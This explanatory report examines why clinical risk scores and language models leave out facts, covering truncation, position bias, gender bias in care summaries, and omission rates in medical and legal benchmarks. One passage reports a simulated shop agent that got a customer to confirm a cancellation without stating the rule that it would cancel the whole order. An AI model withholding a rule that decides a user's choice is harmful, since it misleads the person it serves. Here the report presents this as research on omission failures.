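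The new version still gives no warning for some patients. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that window, and the researchers excluded them. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases.

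The results also depend on what counts as sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. Three standard definitions gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94. For the definition used in training, the AUC was no lower when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. But it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. The new version seems to rely less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, but it still relies on them.

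Hospitals often mute repeat alerts because so many alerts are false. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated this with 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC to 0.53. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the muting then hides the later, correct alert. The hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, which probably lowered all three figures.

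### When simple scores beat experts

Doctors and nurses know far more about a patient than a short formula includes, but the formula often predicts better. Psychologists have argued this since the 1950s. A formula gives a fact the same weight every time, while people are inconsistent and get distracted by vivid details that predict little.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* compared triage nurses in an emergency department with a model that used only temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and white blood cell count. The model caught 76.4% of severe cases and the nurses caught 54.3%. It also raised more false alarms (4.7% against 3.1%), so part of its lead came from a lower threshold for raising an alarm. The model also had information the nurses usually lacked, because a white cell count needs a blood test and the result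 is rarely back at triage.

In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, the patients who joined the hospital's programme had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. The same number of patients chosen by the health-trained model would have had 7.6%, and even those chosen by the cost-trained model would have had 4.7%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also limited who enrolled, so doctors' judgement does not explain the whole difference. In a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database (2019), the data scientist Rayid Ghani said his team had found that algorithms in health, criminal justice and education were biased, but less so than the people making the same decisions. The team had not published those comparisons.

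A simple score is most likely to beat experts when it predicts what its users care about and can learn from many similar past cases. When the target is poor, whether the score does better depends on how performance is measured. The patients picked by the model trained on costs had more chronic illness than those actually enrolled, but a smaller share of them were Black (17.2% against 19.2%).

Doctors should also rely on a score only when the facts it leaves out are minor for the patient in question. A formula based on age, kidney function and blood pressure might predict the harms of ibuprofen better than doctors do across a thousand patients, and still be badly wrong about a woman who has already had a bleeding ulcer while taking it. Her doctor should overrule the score, because that bleed outweighs everything in the formula. Doctors who overrule a good score for weaker reasons will tend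 to make worse predictions. They need to know which facts the score used to judge when overruling it is justified.

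## Why do language models drop or discount facts when they summarise or advise?

A risk score can use only the inputs its designers chose, whereas a language model can take in a whole patient record written in ordinary prose, so it has a chance of using the one line that matters. But software usually converts the record first and cuts it to fit the model's input limit, and sometimes searches it for passages that look relevant. Facts can disappear during this preparation, or later when the model uses what it receives, chooses what to include and puts it into words.

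Suppose the 74-year-old woman with the arthritic knee has a medical record that mentions her bleeding stomach ulcer only once, and her doctor asks a language model for a summary before prescribing ibuprofen.

### File conversion

The software may never import the part of the file that mentions the ulcer. Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* says that Gemini Notebook, a tool for asking questions about one's own documents, does not import footnotes or comments from Google files. If a colleague had added the comment "bled on this" beside ibuprofen in the drug list, the tool would not receive it. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* and Google's *Document understanding*, a guide for programmers who build on the Gemini models, describe similar gaps.

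| Product | What it may not read |
|---|---|
| Gemini Notebook | Footnotes and comments in Google files, and images on web pages |
| Claude | Charts and images in PDFs of more than 100 pages, and images inside any other kind of document |
| ChatGPT | Images inside files that the user saves to a project or a custom chatbot |
| Gemini, through Google's programming interface | Charts, diagrams and formatting in most files other than PDFs |

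Some of these limits would surprise most users. Claude can read the charts in a 100-page PDF but not those in a 101-page one. ChatGPT can read a chart in a PDF attached to a chat but may not read it when the same PDF is a project file. *AI Document Summaries*, Lojo's guide for the trade site TechRepublic, says that Google's programming interface reads only the first sheet of a spreadsheet. If a hospital workbook had current drugs on the first sheet and past admissions on the second, the interface would not read the record of the ulcer.

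The limits also change quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* still warned that ChatGPT discarded images from documents, except for PDFs on the Enterprise plan. By December, OpenAI described reading charts in PDFs as a general feature of ChatGPT.

### Truncation and search

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* reports that, as of June 2026, the product's window held 128,000 tokens, or about 200 pages, and up to 110,000 of them could come from uploaded documents. If a single document was longer than that, the software gave the model the first 110,000 tokens and put the rest in a search index. If the woman's record ran to 150,000 tokens in date order, the model would receive her most recent notes only if a search found them.

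With several documents, the software divided 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divided another 55,000 in proportion to what remained of each. If a user uploads a contract of 30,000 tokens and a report of 190,000, each first gets 27,500 tokens. The contract has 2,500 left and the report 162,500, so the contract gets another 55,000 × 2,500 / 165,000, or about 830. If the software takes each document from the beginning, it omits the last 1,670 or so tokens of the contract, which is between two and three pages. Exclusions often appear at the end of a contract.

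The question affects whether a search recovers the missing part. OpenAI's GPT-series models ran one search per prompt, and its o-series models usually ran two or three. OpenAI says this works well for specific questions but can work poorly for summaries of very large documents, probably because a summary request gives the search little to look for. For example, "Has she ever had a stomach bleed?" should find the ulcer, but "summarise her history" contains no words that point to it.

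Search tools also split documents into passages, which can separate a rule from its exception. Lojo gives a hypothetical example of a vendor's proposal that offers next-day support in its main section, while an appendix limits the offer to weekdays and excludes one region. A search for "support" might return the offer without the appendix.

Many search tools find passages by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) reviews experiments in which changing the start of a text affected its embedding more than making the same change in the middle or at the end. Searches also did worse when the relevant content came late in a text. A search for the ulcer may therefore miss a ten-page discharge letter that mentions it on the last page.

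Users don't always find out that the software has cut their document. In *Copilot in Word*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Dennis (2026) describes asking the assistant to read a document of about 65,000 words and realising only from its answer that it had not read everything. When Dennis asked why, Copilot replied that Word had truncated the text. A chatbot's account of its own workings may be wrong, but when Dennis opened the same file in a separate Copilot app, it found a passage near the end. This suggests that the fault lay in how Word passed on the document, not in the model.

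### The middle of a long input

A model may make poor use of some of the record even when it receives all of it. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper that found language models used a relevant document best when it came at the start or end of the input and worst when it came in the middle. One proposed cause is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the next word. Research reviewed in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) suggests that tokens at both ends of the input get extra attention regardless of their meaning.

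That finding concerned models that are now long out of date. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer ones. Each model was given 20 documents followed by a question that only one document answered, and that document was moved among five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. With 500 questions at each position, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. The gap was often larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. These figures are for models answering without extended reasoning. Li and colleagues found that position made almost no difference for models that reason at length first.

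The order of answer options can affect a model's answers more than the order of documents. When Li and colleagues moved the correct answer among four options, GPT-5.2's score varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese. This matters for any system that asks a model to choose from a list of treatments.

Other 2026 tests had more mixed results. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash found facts almost perfectly wherever they appeared in the input, while Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy at drawing inferences fell to nearly 50% in the middle of the input. *MGAL* (2026) reports the lowest accuracy in the middle for tasks about single words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they had to restore a missing sentence. Studies reviewed in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that the effect of position varies with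 the model, the input length and the task. The effect may be small when a search tool supplies the passages, because a bad position reduces the influence of misleading passages as much as useful ones.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest recent effects. The researchers placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long input. When the rest of the input was unanswered maths problems, four recent models scored 16 to 56 points lower with the problem in the middle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, fell from 100% to 68% with an input of 8,000 tokens, even though it reasoned before answering. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought every model to within four points of its best score.

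Li and colleagues moved a fact and kept the question at the end, while Zhang and colleagues moved the question, so their results don't contradict each other. In an earlier set of five models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, so the models had often solved the wrong problem. The sentence about the ulcer is more like the facts in the first test, while a consultant's request in the middle of a referral file, such as "please check her kidney function before the next dose", is more like the problems in the second. Zhang and colleagues also found that the makers of the four recent models left position tests out of their main results tables, which makes it hard for a buyer to check how position affects a model's answers.

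The length of an input may do more harm than a fact's position in it. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) concludes that newer models have largely overcome the problem of missing facts in the middle of an input. However, accuracy at detecting depression from people's writing fell to about 50–53% once inputs passed roughly 70,000 tokens. GPT-5's precision stayed at 95%, so few of the people it flagged were false alarms. If its accuracy fell as far as the others', nearly all its errors must have been people with depression whom it missed.

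An instruction meant to prevent hallucinations can make omissions worse. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, telling ChatGPT-5-mini not to make things up made it miss facts in the middle and later parts of the input once the input filled more than 60% of the context window. DeepSeek and Claude showed no comparable collapse.

A fact's position in the text probably explains few omissions when a large, recent model looks up facts in English. It explains more with small models, in some other languages, and when a file contains many similar entries. The newest OpenAI model in these tests is GPT-5.2, and ChatGPT now offers GPT-6.2, so the remaining effect may already be smaller.

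### Single mentions

When a model summarises a long record, it is probably more likely to include facts that the record repeats. Suppose each mention of a fact has a 30% chance of appearing in the summary, independently of the others. A fact with ten mentions then appears 97% of the time, and a fact with one mention 30% of the time. If the software summarises each document and then summarises the summaries, as OpenAI suggests for large collections, the chances fall to 61% and 9%. A one-stage summary would almost certainly include the woman's knee pain, which comes up at every visit, but might omit her ulcer.

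This calculation is crude, since a good model also takes importance into account and should treat a bleeding ulcer as serious. But a second reason to expect typical content to survive is that a language model writes by predicting likely words, and most summaries of patients with bad knees are about pain, walking and painkillers. Dissent can be lost for both reasons. If nine members of a panel recommend a drug and one warns of a rare side effect, "the panel recommended the drug" is a natural summary that omits the warning. Favouring typical content is close to the opposite of Guo and Spiess's rule for naive readers, which is to show whatever is most surprising.

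The idea that exceptions, dissent and single mentions disappear faster than typical content is still conjecture. The available measurements mostly concern where a fact appears, not how often. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) scored how closely summaries matched each part of their source. Average scores were 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end, so the beginning had only a small advantage. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that many models ignore material from the middle of the source, which in a debate could leave out whoever spoke then.

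*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes the closest evidence on minority views. When researchers sorted tweets by dialect before asking for a summary, the summary could favour whichever group came first. A summary might therefore keep a minority view that comes early, but few records put their exceptions first.

### Gaps that raters cannot see

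Training may also teach models to leave things out. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what they liked. Suppose raters compare two summaries of the woman's record, one of which mentions the ulcer in a slightly awkward extra sentence. Raters who have read the whole record will prefer that summary, but those who have read only the summaries may prefer the other because it reads better and they can't tell that anything is missing. Many such comparisons would train the model to leave out exceptions.

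This is also conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to check a system's answers about papers they had written. One scientist called an answer about testing a microphone array "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main test. A language-model developer who reviewed the same answer also noticed that crucial information was missing, but didn't catch an error in the order of the tests that the scientist found. So a non-expert can sometimes notice an omission, at least when looking for errors. The paper also cites a survey which found that, among studies where people evaluated machine-written text, only 28% used experts in the subject.

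Raters might also favour longer answers, which would push models towards including more. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on ratings of the same answers, one with ratings from people who had read the sources and one with ratings from people who had not, and then count the facts each copy leaves out.

### Care records of men and women

Some omissions depend on who the record is about. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people who received care from a London local authority. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to make a second version of each description that changed only the person's gender. Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Any consistent difference between the summaries of the two versions therefore came from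 the summarising model.

Rickman counted the words for health problems in the summaries:

| Model | Physical health, women | Physical health, men | Mental health, women | Mental health, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google, 2024) | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| BART (Meta, 2019) | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
| T5 (Google, 2019) | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |

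Only Gemma's differences were statistically significant. It used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health when the person was a man. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of Rickman's measures. BART and T5 showed no significant difference on health words, but they sometimes included different details for men and women. In one case, BART wrote that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but did not write this about the man.

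The overall gap in Gemma's summaries is small, but some individual summaries differ sharply. A man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching woman's summary mentioned only "health complications". Gemma described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times, and used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Women's summaries more often began by describing the document ("The text describes...") instead of the person. A care manager who reads that a man has a complex medical history, and that a woman with the same conditions lives in a town house, may well decide that his case is more urgent. The study did not test whether such differences change the care people get.

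Rickman also checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms to see whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. There were only 18 hallucinated diagnoses, so the differences arose mainly because Gemma left out the women's problems or described them vaguely. The descriptions were at most 500 words long, which rules out truncation and search as causes.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the bias comes from one model's training choices and isn't inherent in the technology. Llama 3's result supports this, at least for gender in short care records. But both models were small and dated from 2024, and a hospital can't assume a newer model behaves like either without running the same kind of test.

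### The hose and the rest of the order

Extended reasoning seems to help models find facts in long inputs, but it doesn't ensure that they pass those facts on. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied language models acting as customer-service agents, with another language model playing the customer. Some agents had to use a "think" tool before every step, which let them write notes that the customer could not see.

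In one case, a customer wanted to return some items and cancel a garden hose from a pending order, but the shop's rules allowed an agent to cancel only the whole order. The agent without the tool explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order and just return the other items. The agent with the tool wrote a private note about the orders, the refund and the reason for cancelling, then asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rule. The customer agreed, not knowing that this would cancel the whole order.

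The agent had access to the shop's policy but apparently failed to pick out the rule that mattered for the customer's decision. Nothing in the case suggests that the agent meant to hide the rule, which doesn't appear in the private note that the researchers print.

One study compared five models, including GPT-5, on shop, airline and phone tasks. A tool that forced the agents to think lowered the success rate in ten of the fifteen comparisons. GPT-5 completed 74.8% of the shop tasks without the tool and 69.6% with it. But GPT-4.1 improved on the airline tasks, from 44% to 52%.

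To test whether missing information caused the failures, the researchers took 214 failed conversations in which GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 had used the tool, and paired each with a successful attempt at the same task. They went back to the customer's last decision before the agent made its first change, such as cancelling an order. Then they rewrote the agent's message in one of four ways and let the conversation continue.

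| What the researchers added to the message | Wrong first change corrected | Task eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words with no new facts | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The agent's private notes from the failed attempt | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| The missing facts, from a successful attempt without the tool | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Private notes from a successful attempt with the tool | 16.4% | 25.6% |

When the agent was rerun, supplying the missing facts nearly doubled the share of wrong first changes that it corrected, compared with adding padding. The facts hardly affected whether the whole task succeeded, perhaps because the agent made other mistakes later. With padding alone, 19% of the failed tasks succeeded, presumably because a rerun gives the agent another chance. Missing information therefore explains only some of the failures.

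Showing the private notes from the failed attempts helped no more than padding did. If the agents had usually written down the crucial fact but not passed it on, showing the notes should have helped more. It seems that in many cases the agents never wrote the fact down.

When failed conversations lacked information that successful ones contained, it was most often a correction of something the customer had wrong or a rule that limited what the customer could do. Options were missing least often. These findings come from simulated customers and a separate note-taking tool, so they may not apply to real customers or to newer models with built-in reasoning.

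The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, an instruction to tell customers about relevant facts, rules, options and consequences before asking them to decide. With the thinking tool on, the instruction raised GPT-4o's success rate across the shop and airline tasks from 52.3% to 57.6%, almost the same as its 57.8% without the tool. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 59.2% to 62.6%, still below its 64.6% without the tool.

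## How often do language-model systems leave out what matters?

In most tests on medical tasks, language models leave out something the case needs more often than they recommend something harmful or state something false. The size of the difference depends on what the researchers counted, and for some tasks the pattern reverses.

### Advice on real consultations

The most detailed figures on advice come from the NOHARM benchmark. Wu and colleagues built it from 100 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to Stanford specialists in ten fields, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology. Physicians rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. The 2026 version adds ten altered copies of each question and covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before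 answering.

The best system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst system's in 24.6%. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

These figures come from a rubric, not from patients, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm in practice. The cases are also harder than average, since each was puzzling enough that a doctor asked a specialist about it. The 1,000 altered copies add less evidence than 1,000 separate cases would, because a model that does badly on one version of a case tends to do badly on the others. With correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between versions of the same case, the 1,100 items provide about as much evidence as 116 to 183 independent cases.

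The 2026 version scores each answer on recall and precision. Recall is the weighted share of a case's appropriate actions that the answer covers. An action has a weight of 1 if omitting it would do mild harm, 8 for moderate harm and 24 for severe harm. If a case calls for an urgent blood test (24), a change of drug (8) and two pieces of advice about diet (1 each), an answer that leaves out only the blood test has a recall of 10/34, or 29%, while one that includes only the blood test has a recall of 24/34, or 71%. Naming the right drug at the wrong dose earns half the points.

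Precision falls when an answer includes inappropriate actions, and equivocal ones have a weight of one-third. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a high value for one cannot make up for a very low value for the other. The weights treat a severe omission as 24 times as bad as a mild one, but nobody measured that ratio. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models.

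### Why recall falls short of precision

The systems did worse on recall than on precision, probably in part because of how Wu and colleagues compiled the list of actions. They asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions on each case, then merged the 17,278 suggestions into a final list of 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. In the benchmark's first version, from December 2025, models recommended an average of 5 to 14 actions per case. An answer can keep its precision high by naming a few safe steps, but for full recall it has to include every step the physicians approved from the eight models' combined suggestions.

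Some models also give much sparser advice than others. In the December version, OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest "restraint" of the 31 models, meaning that few of its recommendations were equivocal. It also had the lowest "completeness", which is the share of cases in which a model recommends every highly important action. It scored 28.2%, compared with 67.1% for the best model. Completeness is a harsh measure, because a model that has a 90% chance of recommending each of five needed actions, independently of the others, recommends all five in only 59% of cases.

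Across 176 models and combinations of models, those that showed more restraint tended to give less complete advice (a correlation of −0.69). Safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint, so very sparse advice carried more potential harm than somewhat fuller advice.

Longer answers have more room for needed actions, which could make wordy models look safer. In the 2026 version, Wu and colleagues tested this by lowering the recall of any answer longer than the longest expert reference. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is good evidence that length does not determine it. The test does not show how many omissions would disappear if every model wrote more.

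### What guessing would produce

Most severe errors would be omissions even if a system had no medical knowledge. Suppose a case has 40 possible actions, of which four are dangerous to skip and four are dangerous to take. A system that picks ten actions at random will, on average, skip three of the four necessary actions and take one of the four dangerous ones. Omissions then make up 75% of its severe errors because it leaves out 30 actions and includes only ten. If eight actions were dangerous to skip instead of four, the share would rise to 86%.

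In the December version, Wu and colleagues compared the models with a system that chose at random. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the models' severe errors and 63.9% of the random system's. The difference of about 13 percentage points shows that the models tended towards omission, but much less than one would infer from the 76.6% alone.

People have also repeated the 76.6% figure without its correct denominator. Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors but only 50.2% of harmful errors of all grades. The abstract of the December version says just "errors", and Gringras cites the figure as a share of all clinical errors. In a *Fortune* newsletter, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, Lazarus (2026) gives it as a share of all harmful errors and attributes it to the newer systems in the July 2026 results. Lazarus also describes the 1,100 items as real cases, although 1,000 of them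 are altered copies.

A high share of omissions can be a sign of progress. If developers teach a model to stop recommending dangerous drugs but it still leaves out tests, it makes fewer errors, and omissions make up a larger share of those that remain. But this doesn't seem to explain the differences between the systems in the 2026 version, where the weaker models had the higher share of omissions among their severe errors.

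### Summaries of medical records

The evidence that omission is the main failure in summaries is fairly limited. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) call omission the most common failure and cite two studies, both of models from 2023.

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians in San Diego to try a summary tool built into their hospital's record system (*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*). The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments by topic. Missing information came up 46 times and hallucinations or other false statements five times. One physician noted that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, even though one of the summarised notes mentioned it.

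The 46 and the 5 are therefore counts of physicians' comments. Nobody compared every summary with its source line by line, so gaps the physicians overlooked were not counted. On the other hand, the tool used the same prompt for emergency and primary-care doctors, so some comments may reflect what a particular specialty wanted to see.

Another 27 comments were about technical limits, mostly the tool's 8,192-token window. One summary could cover only two notes. The patient's doctor would lose information in these cases too, so a broader definition of omission would raise the count from 46 comments to 73. Current models accept far longer inputs, so this part of the problem is largely out of date. One of the five false statements could also count as underweighting, because a patient's narrowed heart valve was described as "severe" in a cardiology note but moderate in the summary.

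For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), two doctors in training checked each of 100 GPT-4 summaries against the emergency physician's note. They found at least one omission in 47% of the summaries, a hallucination in 42%, and an inaccuracy (something the note contradicted) in 10%. The five-point difference between omissions and hallucinations could be due to chance, and it could disappear if inaccuracies were counted as hallucinations.

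The hallucination figure is also somewhat inflated, because 15 of the 48 hallucinations the researchers categorised were GPT-4's guesses at words they had deleted to de-identify the notes. A hospital using complete notes would not have this problem. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, but the worst single error was a hallucination. GPT-4 filled a deletion with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine.

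*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke treatment, found that single models giving advice had an average omission rate of 38.5% and an average hallucination rate of 33.6%.

### One set of notes, four ratios

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of mock consultations. They report that 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences were omissions, meaning the note should have covered them and didn't, and that 1.47% of the 12,999 note sentences were hallucinations, meaning the transcript did not support them. Because the denominators differ, the omission rate is about 2.3 times the hallucination rate, but there were about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations.

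| Measure | Omissions | Hallucinations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences (transcript or note) | 3.45% | 1.47% | 2.3 |
| Average number per note | 3.8 | 0.42 | 9.0 |
| Average number per note that could change diagnosis or treatment | 0.64 | 0.19 | 3.4 |
| Share that could change diagnosis or treatment | 16.7% | 44% | 0.4 |

The third row is probably the most useful for a doctor about to sign a note, because it shows the number of serious omissions and serious hallucinations per note. Serious omissions are much more common, although each hallucination is more likely to be serious. The 450 notes come from only 25 consultations, which the researchers ran through 18 set-ups. The number of omissions depended heavily on the set-up, as the same consultations produced 84 with one prompt and 235 with another method.

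Omissions may have become more prominent because false statements have declined faster. In Williams and colleagues' study, the older GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated in 64% of summaries and left something out in 50%, while GPT-4 hallucinated in 42% and left something out in 47%. GPT-4's summaries were also about a third shorter, which left less room for false statements and more chance of leaving things out. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study of consultation notes in which BART, a 2019 model, averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note. In their own study, errors were about 90% lower and omissions about 40% lower, though the two studies may not have counted in the same way.

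### Six stages of cancer care

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from October 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. They split each patient's care into stages and gave the models only what doctors had known at that point. They then used a language model to mark whether each required item was right, partly right, wrong or missing. For items about clinical decisions, the results across all 30 models were:

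| Stage of care | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Work-up (choosing tests) | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging (how far the cancer has spread) | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

The pattern makes sense because a request to stage a tumour names the categories that the answer must contain, while a request for a work-up does not specify which tests to include. In staging, models nearly always fill in the categories, and their errors are wrong choices, such as mistaking ordinary lymph nodes for cancerous ones. In work-ups, models often proposed a biopsy and scans but left out hepatitis B screening, or the hearing and dental checks that patients need before treatment.

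When Zhang and colleagues combined decisions with two other kinds of item, omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of the 30 models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 7.1% omissions and 7.4% errors. GPT-5.1 had the fewest omissions (5.2%), and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical model, had the most (42.5%). These totals depend on the mix of tasks, so a benchmark with more staging questions and fewer about tests could find more errors than omissions in many of the same models.

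These totals also leave out some false statements, because claims that the record did not support were checked separately. In follow-up, where only 1.0% of decision items were wrong, the median model made at least one unsupported claim in 50.6% of cases.

The wording of the question also affects the count. When the researchers asked a vaguer question but kept the records and the marking the same, decision scores fell in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. In work-up, 88% of answers scored lower. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, since the vaguer question did not ask for everything on the marking list, but a busy doctor who types a vague question still needs the missing tests.

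A yes-or-no question leaves even less room for omission than staging does. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) asked models whether patients could manage at home, needed to see a doctor in person, or needed medical resources such as tests. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health recommended less care than the patient needed, so systems don't all err in the same direction.

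### Court cases

Outside medicine, the best figures come from law. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 American civil rights cases. They compared these summaries with legal experts' summaries using a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought, and gave the models the item definitions in advance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. Precision was at least ten percentage points higher than recall for ten of the 12 models.

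A precision of 66.6% means that about a third of the details the model gave were not in the expert's summary. Some of those details may have been true, so invented facts were probably rarer than that. Because the expert's summary is the standard, the comparison also cannot detect anything that both the model and the expert left out.

Models did well on simple items, such as the filing date, and badly on items that few cases have, including settlements and related cases. This gives some support to the idea that models leave out unusual facts more often than typical ones, and a settlement may well be the most important fact in a case. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on longer cases, with a checklist score about 10% lower at 512,000 tokens than at 32,000.

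The models could find much of what they left out. When the researchers had models go through the documents in pieces and fill in the checklist, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the top models' summaries. Many of the omissions therefore probably came from selecting what to include in the summary rather than from reading the documents.

Comparable figures are scarce in finance and public administration, where the main exception is a pilot in asylum decisions.

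### Scoring the same answer twice

Scorers can disagree widely about omissions. Gringras had two language models score the same answers under different instructions. One found a harmful omission in 551 answers, and the other scored 477 of those (86.6%) zero for omission. Two physicians who used the second model's rubric agreed with that model about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras therefore attributes the disagreement to the rubric, which caps the omission score at 1 out of 4 for a refusal that refers the person to help they can use.

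Technical failures can also inflate the count of omissions. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the questions that Gringras framed as coming from doctors, nearly always because it had reached its output limit. The benchmark scored each blank as the worst possible omission, although a doctor would notice a blank answer at once and may not notice that a summary has left out an ulcer.

NOHARM's baseline also rose between versions. In the December 2025 version, advising nothing beyond reassurance risked severe harm in about 29% of cases, while in the 2026 version the figure for doing nothing was 37%. Both versions have 100 cases and 4,249 actions, and a system that recommends nothing cannot get worse, so the increase probably comes from changes in the scoring. It would therefore be unwise to compare the models' harm rates across the two versions.

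Language models may miss many omissions when they count them without a checklist. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a model that checked clinical notes had an AUC of 0.811 for detecting wrong statements and 0.575 for detecting omissions, where 0.5 is chance. NOHARM and the cancer study largely avoid this problem because their automatic graders look for specific items. In the cancer study, the grader agreed with experts on 80.1% of items, and the experts agreed with one another on 84.0%.

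The number of omissions found depends on the search method, even when clinicians decide which ones count. Lin and colleagues had two programs each suggest up to ten possible omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary from one program and 3.3 from the other, so a count of confirmed omissions is better read as a minimum.

### Doctors without AI

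Doctors leave things out too. For the December version of NOHARM, ten specialists in internal medicine answered a subset of 30 cases with internet searches and reference works but no AI. The average model scored 15.6 percentage points higher than they did on completeness, with no clear difference in restraint. On overall safety, the best model was 9.7 points ahead of the doctors and the weakest models were 19.2 points behind. The comparison may favour the models slightly, because language models suggested the actions on the list.

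Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions. Their own model's notes averaged 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, so the model made fewer false statements but left out about as much. Omissions outnumber errors in the human notes too, by about four to one, so the imbalance comes partly from note-taking itself rather than from language models.

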